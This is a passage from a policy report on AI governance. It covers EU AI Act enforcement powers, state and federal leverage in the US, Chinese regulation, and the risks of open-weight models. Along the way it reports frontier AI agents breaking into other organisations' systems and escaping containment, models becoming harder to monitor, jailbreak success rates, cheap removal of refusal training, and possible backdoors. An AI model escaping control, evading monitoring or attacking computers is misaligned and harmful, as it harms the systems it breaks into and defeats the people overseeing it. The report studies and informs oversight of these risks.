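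The Commission can fine a company only if it finds that the company acted intentionally or negligently, and it must first send the company preliminary findings and let it respond. The Commission's procedural rules allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. According to the text published by the Future of Life Institute, the Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine, so it could still penalise a breach from July 2026 in the summer of 2031.

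A dangerous model might cause harm long before then, so the procedural rules allow interim measures. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the law, the Commission can keep a model off the market even before opening a case. This is the Commission's fastest power, but also the one a company would be most likely to challenge in court, because Article 101 does not mention it.

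Article 101 also sets no daily penalty for a company that keeps refusing to comply, though an AI developer that delays risks a larger fine at the end. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA), which regulates online platforms, allows daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily turnover.

| Power | When the Commission can use it | Known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | To check whether a provider complies | More than 30 companies in August; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
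| Evaluation (Article 92) | When information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risk | None |
| Required measures (Article 93) | To secure compliance, reduce risk or remove a model | None |
| Interim measures | Urgent risk of serious damage and an apparent breach | None |
| Fine (Article 101) | After preliminary findings and a chance to reply | None |

### Alerts from the Scientific Panel

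A panel of 60 independent scientists can warn the AI Office about a model by sending it a "qualified alert". The European Commission appointed the panel on 1 June 2026, according to its *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026) explains that the panel needs reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for systemic risk. The alert must give the reasons and the relevant facts.

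The panel needs a simple majority to issue an alert, or 31 votes if all 60 members take part. The Commission can respond by demanding information, evaluating the model, requiring measures or designating the model as posing systemic risk. If a third of its members, or 20 people, agree, the panel can instead ask the Commission to request information from a provider, though the AI Office may refuse.

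The panel is probably most valuable because its members do not answer to the Commission's political leaders, who may have other reasons to avoid a fight with an American company. A public alert would make it harder for the Commission to defend inaction. The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October but does not appear to have issued an alert by early December.

The panel's members were chosen for their expertise, and some of that expertise comes from working with developers. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, co-founded Apollo Research, which now assesses OpenAI's models from inside the company. The AI Office would have to consider that tie before asking him to evaluate an OpenAI model. Panel members publish declarations of interest, so outsiders can check for other ties.

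Businesses can also start an inquiry. The European Commission has opened a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model and suspect its provider of breaking the rules. These companies may notice a change in the model's behaviour before officials do, but they have good reason not to report a supplier they depend on.

### The record from August to December 2026

Before August, the AI Office could only ask companies to cooperate. It sought access to Anthropic's Mythos for months before the company agreed in June, according to The Next Web. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about their models' break-ins before announcing them, officials said on 31 July, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. One official left open whether the Commission would follow up more formally.

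The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its powers began. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*). She did not name the recipients. She also said the Commission had left out some providers because it had already been in close dialogue with them (Nemko Digital, 2026, *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests*).

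The Code of Practice's chairs had expected only 5 to 15 providers to have systemic-risk duties. If they were roughly right, most of the 30 or more recipients had only the basic duties on documentation and copyright. A broad first round makes sense for a new supervisor because it shows which companies have the required documents, but it also gives officials a lot to read.

In October, on the day of the panel's special meeting, the German news agency dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported that the Commission had demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about the attacks. Five days later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called the matter an investigation. In a speech that day, quoted by Constantin, Virkkunen said the office's requests covered issues such as security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

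By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk, it wanted to know the number of incidents, their effects in the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and their security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are technically harder to monitor. That question may matter most, because it concerns whether developers can still rely on one of their main safeguards.

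Bloomberg then reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal cases against both companies. Its sources said the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, which would be one way to avoid the dispute over the Act's research exemption. But the Commission told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

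As of 6 December 2026, the Commission had announced no evaluations, orders or fines under the rules for general-purpose models, and it had not opened formal proceedings against anyone. Four months is a short time, and it would have been odd to fine a company before reading its answers. The lack of any announced evaluation is harder to explain, because the Act lets the office test a model to investigate systemic risk without first proving a breach, and several leading models had attacked other organisations' computers that summer.

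### What enforcement of the Digital Services Act suggests

The Commission's closest experience is with the DSA, whose duties began to apply to the largest platforms in late August 2023. The Commission opened its first formal DSA case, against X, just under four months later, on 18 December 2023. If it opens its first AI Act cases in December or January, it will have moved at about the same speed.

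Christoph argues that early DSA cases had an effect even without fines, because platforms saw that the Commission was willing to investigate and took the law more seriously. That seems plausible, but fines can take a long time. The Commission fined X €120 million on 5 December 2025, almost two years after opening the case, with other parts of the case still unresolved. At that pace, a case opened against an AI developer in mid-January 2027 would produce a fine around the end of 2028. By then the company would probably have replaced the models involved several times.

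A second DSA case is a more encouraging precedent. In April 2024 the Commission opened proceedings over TikTok Lite, an app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the rewards in the EU. TikTok suspended them within two days. It also promised not to bring them back, and the Commission made that promise binding in August, 105 days after the case began.

The AI Office could try the same approach with OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI already runs its frontier training offline, so it would give up little by promising the Commission to keep doing so and to report near misses. The public would benefit because a binding commitment would remain in force even if the company later changed its mind. But the office might accept vague promises to get a quick result, and Christoph warns that developers would then conclude it was unwilling to confront them.

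The comparison has limits because much of the evidence against a platform is visible to anyone with an account, whereas the logs of an escaped agent are on the developer's own computers. The officials who began enforcing the DSA could also draw on a larger staff and long experience of competition cases.

Washington is putting political pressure on the enforcement of both laws. President Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs after the EU fined Google $1 billion in July 2026 under another law, the Digital Markets Act, according to The Next Web. In December 2025, weeks after the fine on X, the US government barred Thierry Breton, a former commissioner who had championed the DSA, from entering the country. Neither action has stopped the Commission from enforcing its technology laws, but officials must expect a large fine on an American AI lab to lead to a trade dispute. Within the EU, the data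 protection board and the fundamental rights agency have both called for strong enforcement of the AI rules, according to Wilson Sonsini, a law firm.

### A maximum fine in Brussels and in Sacramento

California's SB 53 allows a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on its severity. OpenAI's revenue in 2025 was about $13 billion, so the ceilings can be compared for one company. Under the EU's Article 101, the maximum would be

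0.03 × $13 billion = $390 million

This is 390 times California's maximum for a single violation. The table also includes New York, whose amended law allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

| | Maximum | Share of 2025 revenue | Time OpenAI took to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | $390 million | 3% | 11 days |
| California, one violation | $1 million | 0.008% | 40 minutes |
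| New York, a later violation, from 2027 | $3 million | 0.023% | 2 hours |

The EU figure would be higher if OpenAI's revenue has grown, because Article 101 uses turnover in the financial year before the decision. California's figure could also be higher, because SB 53 does not specify how to count violations. If a company went 30 days without publishing a required report, the state could argue that it had committed 30 violations, for a total of $30 million, while the company would surely argue that it had committed only one.

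The two laws also treat a laboratory without sales differently. The EU can still fine it up to €15 million, the maximum for any company with turnover below €500 million. California's penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a laboratory below the law's revenue threshold would face no penalty under SB 53, even if it failed to report a serious incident.

A $1 million penalty will not deter a company that expects to gain far more by releasing a model early. It may still matter to a company that is selling shares to the public or bidding for government work, because a court ruling that it had broken its own safety framework would be embarrassing and could lead to other lawsuits. But this depends on the state bringing a case.

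### Who can bring a case in the United States

Only California's Attorney General can sue for penalties under SB 53. Customers, rivals and people harmed by a model cannot, although employees who suffer retaliation can sue under the law's whistleblower provisions. This protects companies from a large number of private lawsuits, but if the Attorney General has other priorities, nobody else can seek these penalties.

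An early dispute shows what an enforcement case might look like. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released its model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high. The company said that the framework's wording was ambiguous, that only models that could also act autonomously over long periods needed the safeguards, and that it had complied with the law.

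OpenAI's reading may have been reasonable, but the dispute shows how a company could defend itself by pointing to an ambiguous sentence in its own framework. As of early December 2026, the Attorney General does not appear to have brought any case under SB 53. New York's law is not yet in force.

### Federal leverage from outside AI law

Even without an AI law, the federal government has power over frontier developers because it is a large customer and controls exports. When it used export controls in June 2026, two Anthropic models came off the market within hours. The Pentagon's longer dispute with Anthropic shows how the government can use its position as a customer.

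Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and early in 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets officials exclude a supplier from defence work, and other contractors may have to stop using its products in their own defence work. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, the law behind President Biden's reporting plan, to make the company comply.

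Federal courts have split over the designations of Anthropic. In August, a court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reported that a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one on 25 September, and that Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The ruling still stood in mid-November, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

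The sums involved are much larger than any state penalty. In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million, which is 200 times California's maximum penalty for one violation, and the designation can also cost the company business with contractors. But the government used this leverage to remove Anthropic's limits on the use of Claude, and had not found the model unsafe for the public.

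The appeals court's reasoning could also create problems for safety rules. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Regulators usually want a developer to have that ability so that the developer can fix a fault or cut off a dangerous user. A developer that hopes to sell to the military now has a reason to give up some of that ability.

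A government that relies on such tools can move fast, but companies cannot predict what will lead it to act. It could use the same power to force a reckless laboratory to fix its security or to punish a careful one for disagreeing with an official.

### Penalties and pressure in China

Chinese regulators have a full set of sanctions for AI services offered to the public. Under the 2023 measures on generative AI, they can warn a provider, criticise it publicly, order it to correct a fault and, in serious cases, suspend the service. Fines come mostly from other laws. Since January 2026, the amended Cybersecurity Law has allowed fines of up to 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million) for the most serious violations. That is roughly five minutes of revenue for Alibaba, which took in about 996 billion yuan in the year to March 2025. The law on personal information allows fines of up to 5% of turnover.

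Losing access to users is the greater threat. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi, China's largest ride-hailing service, because of how it handled personal data. New users could not download the app for about 18 months, and the CAC fined the company 8 billion yuan. The case predates the rules on generative AI, but Chinese developers with popular chatbots are likely to remember it.

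The known AI cases involve smaller targets:

- In August 2023, shortly before the generative AI measures took effect, Apple removed more than 100 ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese app store, telling developers that they lacked the necessary permits.
- In 2024, officials in Chongqing acted against a local company that had offered access to ChatGPT without completing the security assessment.
- In April 2025 the CAC began a three-month campaign against the misuse of AI. By June it said it had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including apps and agents, and removed about 960,000 pieces of content.

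The last of these was a rectification campaign, in which officials choose a type of violation and press platforms to find and remove it within a few months. Campaigns can quickly remove thousands of unfiled apps, but they are poorly suited to frontier models, where the problem may be a single ability that only a long test would reveal.

Chinese officials also give instructions without publishing an order. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information. During that year's national university entrance exam, several leading AI companies stopped their chatbots from answering questions about photographs, and some told users that this was to keep the exam fair. It is unclear how far officials had directed the companies, but they all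 disabled the feature at the same time, and the ability to do that would be valuable in an emergency.

The CAC lists the services that complete the filing, but not those it rejects or its reasons for rejecting them. If officials had privately told a laboratory to hold back a model because of its hacking or biological abilities, the public would probably never have heard about it, so the absence of known cases is only weak evidence that there have been none.

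### Staff, budgets and pay

Reports in 2026 gave different figures for the AI Office's staff. Before the enforcement powers began, Virkkunen told the European Parliament that the office had more than 140 employees, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. On 28 July, Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people. Three days later, McNeil reported that the office was adding 38 people.

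The figures of 36 and "over 40" probably describe much the same unit, perhaps counted on different dates or with temporary staff treated differently. It is less clear how the 38 relate to that unit. If they were all new, the office would have grown to nearly 180. If the Associated Press, for which McNeil wrote, was describing the existing unit as a new team, the office may not have grown. The safest assumption is that about 40 people supervised the most capable models when enforcement began.

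That is a small number, but perhaps enough for some testing. Suppose an evaluation covers the Code's four compulsory risks, with three people working on each for 20 business days. It would take 240 working days of staff time. If half the unit did nothing else, at 220 working days a year each, it could complete

(20 × 220) ÷ 240 ≈ 18 evaluations a year

The office could then test one model a year from each of the 5 to 15 providers that the Code's chairs expected. This estimate is generous, because the other 20 people would have to read every framework and model report, handle incidents and prepare cases that the world's richest companies will contest in court. Christoph reports that Pour Demain, a think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff for this work by 2030, about four times the present number.

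The office can buy some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of outside technical help with AI safety, including tests for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser on general-purpose models.

Pay makes permanent hiring difficult. Specialists on EU contracts, who normally have to be EU citizens, earn a basic salary of roughly €50,000 to €100,000 a year, with low taxes and some allowances. Most US federal salaries are capped a little below $200,000. Anthropic has advertised research posts at more than $300,000, excluding shares. Some people will accept lower pay to work in the public interest, but governments will struggle to keep them once they have young families and offers from AI laboratories.

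The Chinese authorities do not publish how many officials review AI services. The CAC can share the work with provincial offices and draw on state research institutes such as the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, so it probably has far more people available than the AI Office. But most of those people's experience is with content and network security.

CAISI does not appear to publish a headcount either, and its budget is small. In 2024 Congress set aside up to $10 million for its predecessor, while the UK's AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year. By May 2026 CAISI had still completed more than 40 evaluations, and the AI Office had announced none. Developers gave CAISI their models voluntarily, and it could borrow specialists from the intelligence agencies and the national laboratories. The AI Office has stronger legal powers, but it will need similar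 help from people who already know how to test these models.

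## Open-weight and foreign models

The AI Office can order a model off the European market, but the order achieves little if the model is open-weight and thousands of people already have copies, or if the developer is foreign and has no staff or money in Europe. Both problems arise with several of the strongest Chinese models.

### What changes after a download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, so anyone can download and run the model. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) distinguishes open-weight models from fully open-source ones, whose developers also release the code and training data.

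People run copies of open-weight models on computers they choose, so the developer has no record of their requests. When outsiders got past Fable 5's safeguards in June, Anthropic could cut off access within hours and later restore the model with a better filter. The developer of a downloaded model can only publish a safer version and hope that people switch to it.

Request filters run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded copy of a model comes without them. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse requests, which further training can undo. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), undoing it in GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), would take a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

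At $2 per chip-hour, $5,000 buys 2,500 hours on chips that sustain 4 × 10^14 operations per second, or about 3.6 × 10^21 FLOP. Under the Commission's one-third rule, a change to a model would normally have to use at least roughly a thousand times as much compute to make someone the provider of a new systemic-risk model. Someone who strips out the safeguards on this budget therefore takes on no provider's duties unless officials intervene.

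Incident reporting is also less effective, because a developer cannot report misuse it never sees. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks. According to public reports cited by the committee, the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If the model ran on the attacker's own machines, DeepSeek would have had no logs of the attack.

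### What the rules ask of developers who publish weights

The AI Act exempts providers of free and open-source models from the duties to keep technical documentation and to give guidance to companies that build on the model. Providers based outside the EU also do not have to appoint a representative there. To qualify, providers must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets people use, change and share the model freely. The Commission's guidelines exclude licences that require a separate commercial agreement for particular uses.

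A model with systemic risk loses the exemption. This makes sense, because outsiders cannot learn the results of the developer's own tests from published weights, and the danger of misuse is greater when nobody can withdraw the model. The developer's risk assessment before publication matters most, since later monitoring will miss private copies.

California applies its usual thresholds to open-weight models. The federal government requires nothing, and its unpublished August framework reportedly excludes open-weight models. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) notes that a January 2025 export rule would have required licences for the weights of advanced closed models but not for published ones. The Trump administration rescinded the rule before it took effect. Washington also wants more American open models, and RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power,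 and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* found that the US and Chinese AI action plans both call for open models.

China's filing duty applies to services offered to the public, and publishing model weights online is not such a service. A company that downloads the weights and builds a chatbot for Chinese users must itself file or register the chatbot.

The Chinese government encourages open weights for several reasons. DeepSeek's founder told investors in May that China had only 5% of America's computing power, and open release lets developers around the world help improve Chinese models. Chinese chipmakers can tune their hardware to published weights. Banks, ministries and the armed forces can run the models offline, so no foreign supplier can cut them off.

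That support may not last, as *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt and Nong, 2025) warned. At a roundtable held by China's Supreme People's Court in May 2026, the law scholar Chen Bing proposed three tiers of rules. Developers would file basic open models with regulators, frontier models would face security assessments and export controls, and models that bear on national security would mostly stay closed. Another scholar, Huang Li, would ban the publication of weights that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or find flaws in computer systems. Such a ban would probably cover GLM-5.3. None of this is law yet, but the Commerce Ministry has met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu to discuss limits on the most advanced models.

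### What tests of Chinese models found

In its first evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, CAISI found that the company's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get past safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models it tested.

For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers downloaded the model's weights and ran it on the center's own cloud servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of the ten tasks that involved turning a known flaw into a working attack. It seems to have reacted more to the wording of a request than to the task itself. CAISI left the model's built-in refusals in place, so the results understate what someone could get from a modified copy.

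GLM-5.3 followed on 14 August. Z.ai considered it so capable at hacking that it held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The company also acknowledged that it could not control how people used the model after release. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of simulated tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and reported that its own safeguarded models withstood the same attacks, so it would be useful for a government institute to repeat the test.

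Estimates of how far open models trail closed ones at hacking are fairly close. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for GLM-5.3 is six to seven months, according to Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Defenders therefore have about half a year after the first closed model with a dangerous hacking ability appears before anyone can download a similar model.

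Officials have not always published quickly enough to make use of that time. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict Chinese AI*, whose author led AI diplomacy at the State Department, says that CAISI tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of its release, but the results then stayed inside the Commerce Department for months. Other countries can do their own tests. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on 30 October and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

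### American companies that use Chinese models

On 20 November 2026 two House Republicans, Andrew Garbarino of the Homeland Security Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, published the results of a seven-month investigation. They found that American companies, from start-ups to large corporations, increasingly use Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones.

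The three case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb runs adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen on US servers, and an assistant built on these models handles about 80,000 customer exchanges a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer.

The chairmen compare US companies' use of Chinese open-weight models with small American carriers' use of Huawei telephone equipment, which the carriers bought because it was cheap and which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to remove. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure and to build up American alternatives.

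The comparison is only partly convincing. Airbnb's arrangement does not require it to send customers' data to China, and a company can usually replace a model faster than a carrier can replace the equipment on thousands of towers. A model could still contain a backdoor that ordinary tests miss. The chairmen also have a good point about tracing. People can copy a model, adapt it, rename it and put it in another product without disclosing where it came from, and developers have already made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen. If someone found a backdoor in Qwen, many companies would not know whether they were affected. Requiring sellers to tell business customers which model a product is built on would help, and it would be just as useful if the flawed model were American.

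The report also claims that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be at least six months behind in hacking. Barry's estimate suggests that they are still barely six months behind.

### The case for openness

Governments, universities and rival companies can all examine published weights, while outsiders can usually use a closed model only through an API. Researchers who have the weights can check a model's activations for signs that it recognises a test, or search for a hidden trigger. Foreign governments know far more about the open-weight GLM-5.3 than about ByteDance's closed Doubao models.

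Open-weight models also help defenders. Axios reported that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after American models refused to help. A company's filters often cannot distinguish a security team studying an attack from the attacker, but a team running its own copy of a model isn't subject to those filters.

Open models also put pressure on prices and reduce dependence on a few suppliers. A hospital running an open model on its own servers would not lose it if a US order took a company's models offline, as happened to Anthropic's in June. But the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) argues that cheap Chinese models are displacing American open-weight developers, which would leave users with fewer sources of open models.

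The computing power needed to run a large model is weak protection against misuse, though some developers argue that such models are safe to publish because few people can run them. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that most users lack the computing power to do serious harm at scale, and that the United States, which has it, also has better models. But a model with 2.7 trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up 2.7 terabytes, which fits in the memory of about 20 chips with 141 gigabytes each. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, renting them costs about $60 an hour, which a criminal gang could easily afford.

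Publishing weights has large benefits for most models, and the risks are concentrated in a few that are very good at hacking or biology. Developers of those few models could offer them through an API first, let several governments test them, and publish the weights only after defenders have had months to use an equally capable model. Z.ai's two-week delay was a step in this direction, but organisations often need much longer than that to patch their systems.

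### Supervising a company on another continent

Most of the companies with systemic-risk duties in the EU have their laboratories, staff and computers in the United States. The Commission can supervise them because they want European customers. In August it reportedly asked OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind how they stop models from taking unsanctioned actions and what they do when a model breaks containment, according to Mondaq's *AI Round Up August 2026* (2026). The companies have good reason to answer, but EU officials cannot enter their US offices to check the answers.

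A company can also avoid some EU duties by keeping a model off the EU market. In 2024 Meta withheld its new multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU and a European company builds the model into a product anyway, that company becomes the model's provider and would have to document a model it did not train. People elsewhere could also still use the model to attack Europeans.

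Chinese laboratories are harder to supervise from abroad. Borak reported that some of the Commission's August requests went to companies in Asia, but a Chinese developer with few European customers has little to lose by ignoring one. CAISI can test the weights a Chinese company publishes, but it learns nothing from them about the company's security or about models that are still in training or used only internally. Chinese officials have a similar problem with American laboratories and have less to test, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their leading models in mainland China or publish the weights.

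If China restricted the release of its best models, as the Commerce Ministry has discussed, foreign criminals would find them harder to get. Foreign governments would also lose their best source of information about what Chinese laboratories can do.

### Kimi K3 in Beijing, Brussels and California

The Beijing company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026. With 2.7 trillion parameters, it was the largest open-weight language model at the time, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). Within days Moonshot ran short of computing power and stopped taking new subscribers, according to Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. The shortage gave Moonshot a commercial reason to let other companies host the model. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, four days after UK AISI and CAISI published their joint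 test.

Moonshot's duties under EU and California law depend partly on how much compute it used to train K3, which can't be calculated from the parameter count alone. Assuming 30 trillion training tokens, the 6ND formula implies that K3 would pass the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP if it used more than about 56 billion parameters per token (2% of its total), and California's threshold of 10^26 only if it used more than 556 billion (21%). The older Kimi K2 used about 3% of its parameters per token, so K3 is probably above the EU threshold and below California's.

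Even if K3 were below the EU's threshold, its licence would probably disqualify it from the open-source exemption. Companies can use K3 internally for free, but those that want to sell it as a service must make a deal with Moonshot, according to Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope*.

Moonshot is unlikely to count as a large developer in California, where the revenue threshold is $500 million. Its annual recurring revenue, a projection from current sales, was about $300 million in July, according to Cobo's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 Model Sparks US AI Industry Anxiety and Regulatory Debate* (2026). Z.ai's revenue was only $105 million in 2025. If that revenue kept doubling every year, as it has since 2022, Z.ai would not pass $500 million until 2028.

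The table assumes that K3's training compute was between the two thresholds.

| | Beijing | Brussels | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | File the public Kimi chatbot; ethics review of AI research | Notify the Commission; evaluate the model and reduce systemic risks | Nothing |
| When publishing the weights | No filing for the weights | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary and an EU representative | Nothing |
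| After release | Handle complaints and unlawful output on its own service | Report serious incidents and keep assessing the risks | Nothing |
| If Moonshot does not comply | Officials can suspend the service | Fine of up to €15 million, or an order to restrict or withdraw the model | No penalty |

The EU requires the most but would have trouble enforcing its rules. Moonshot could refuse to pay a fine if it had no assets in the EU, and an order to withdraw a model would not affect copies that people had already downloaded. The Chinese government has real power over Moonshot but uses it mainly to regulate services. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration of China's investigation into AI application* reports that in July 2026 the CAC announced the first results of a campaign against "chaos" in AI applications. The campaign involved Huawei, Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek.

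Moonshot may have the most practical means of control, because companies need its agreement to sell K3 as a service. It could require them to filter dangerous requests and report serious misuse. A regulator in Brussels or Beijing could ask Moonshot to impose these terms, though criminals who run their own copies would ignore the licence.

### What governments share

In November 2023, the EU, the United States and China signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. The declaration created no duties, and since then governments have mostly cooperated in smaller groups.

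The most practical of these is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its ten members include the EU, the United States, the UK, Japan and South Korea, but not China. They share methods for testing models and have published a list of good practices and open questions, according to NIST. Common methods help one government rely on another's results, but members do not have to share what they learn about an unreleased model.

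The law also limits the exchange of confidential reports. Under Article 78 of the AI Act, the Commission may share confidential information with a foreign regulator only if the two have a confidentiality agreement. California's law does not list foreign regulators among the recipients with whom officials may share incident reports. If a model run by a Californian company broke into a German hospital's computer network, officials in Sacramento and Brussels could each receive a report of the attack and be unable to compare them.

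The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security would help a little with this. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it on 9 November 2026, as did ten companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert system without the two leading AI powers would miss many of the most important incidents, unless the companies that signed reported them directly.

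Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). The UN includes every relevant country, but Guterres cannot compel any of them to take part.

The EU is also trying again for a global agreement. According to the Financial Times, as summarised by Uuk, officials in Brussels hope that President Trump's losses in the midterm elections have made one more likely. Virkkunen said that the EU was raising the subject in the G7, the G20 and the UN. China belongs to the G20 and the UN but not to the G7, so a G7 agreement might be easier to reach but would cover less. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the November open letter asked EU leaders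 to support it.

China has started its own organisation, the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and 29 countries became founding members in July 2026. It aims to give developing countries better access to AI, and open-weight models are a large part of what China can offer them. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, expects countries that adopt the models to accept China's technical standards too.

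American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither step set up a way for the two governments to exchange test results or warn each other about an escaped model. A warning system would not require either side to reveal how its models work. If an agent from an American laboratory broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would first need to know that it was an accident and whom to call to have it stopped.
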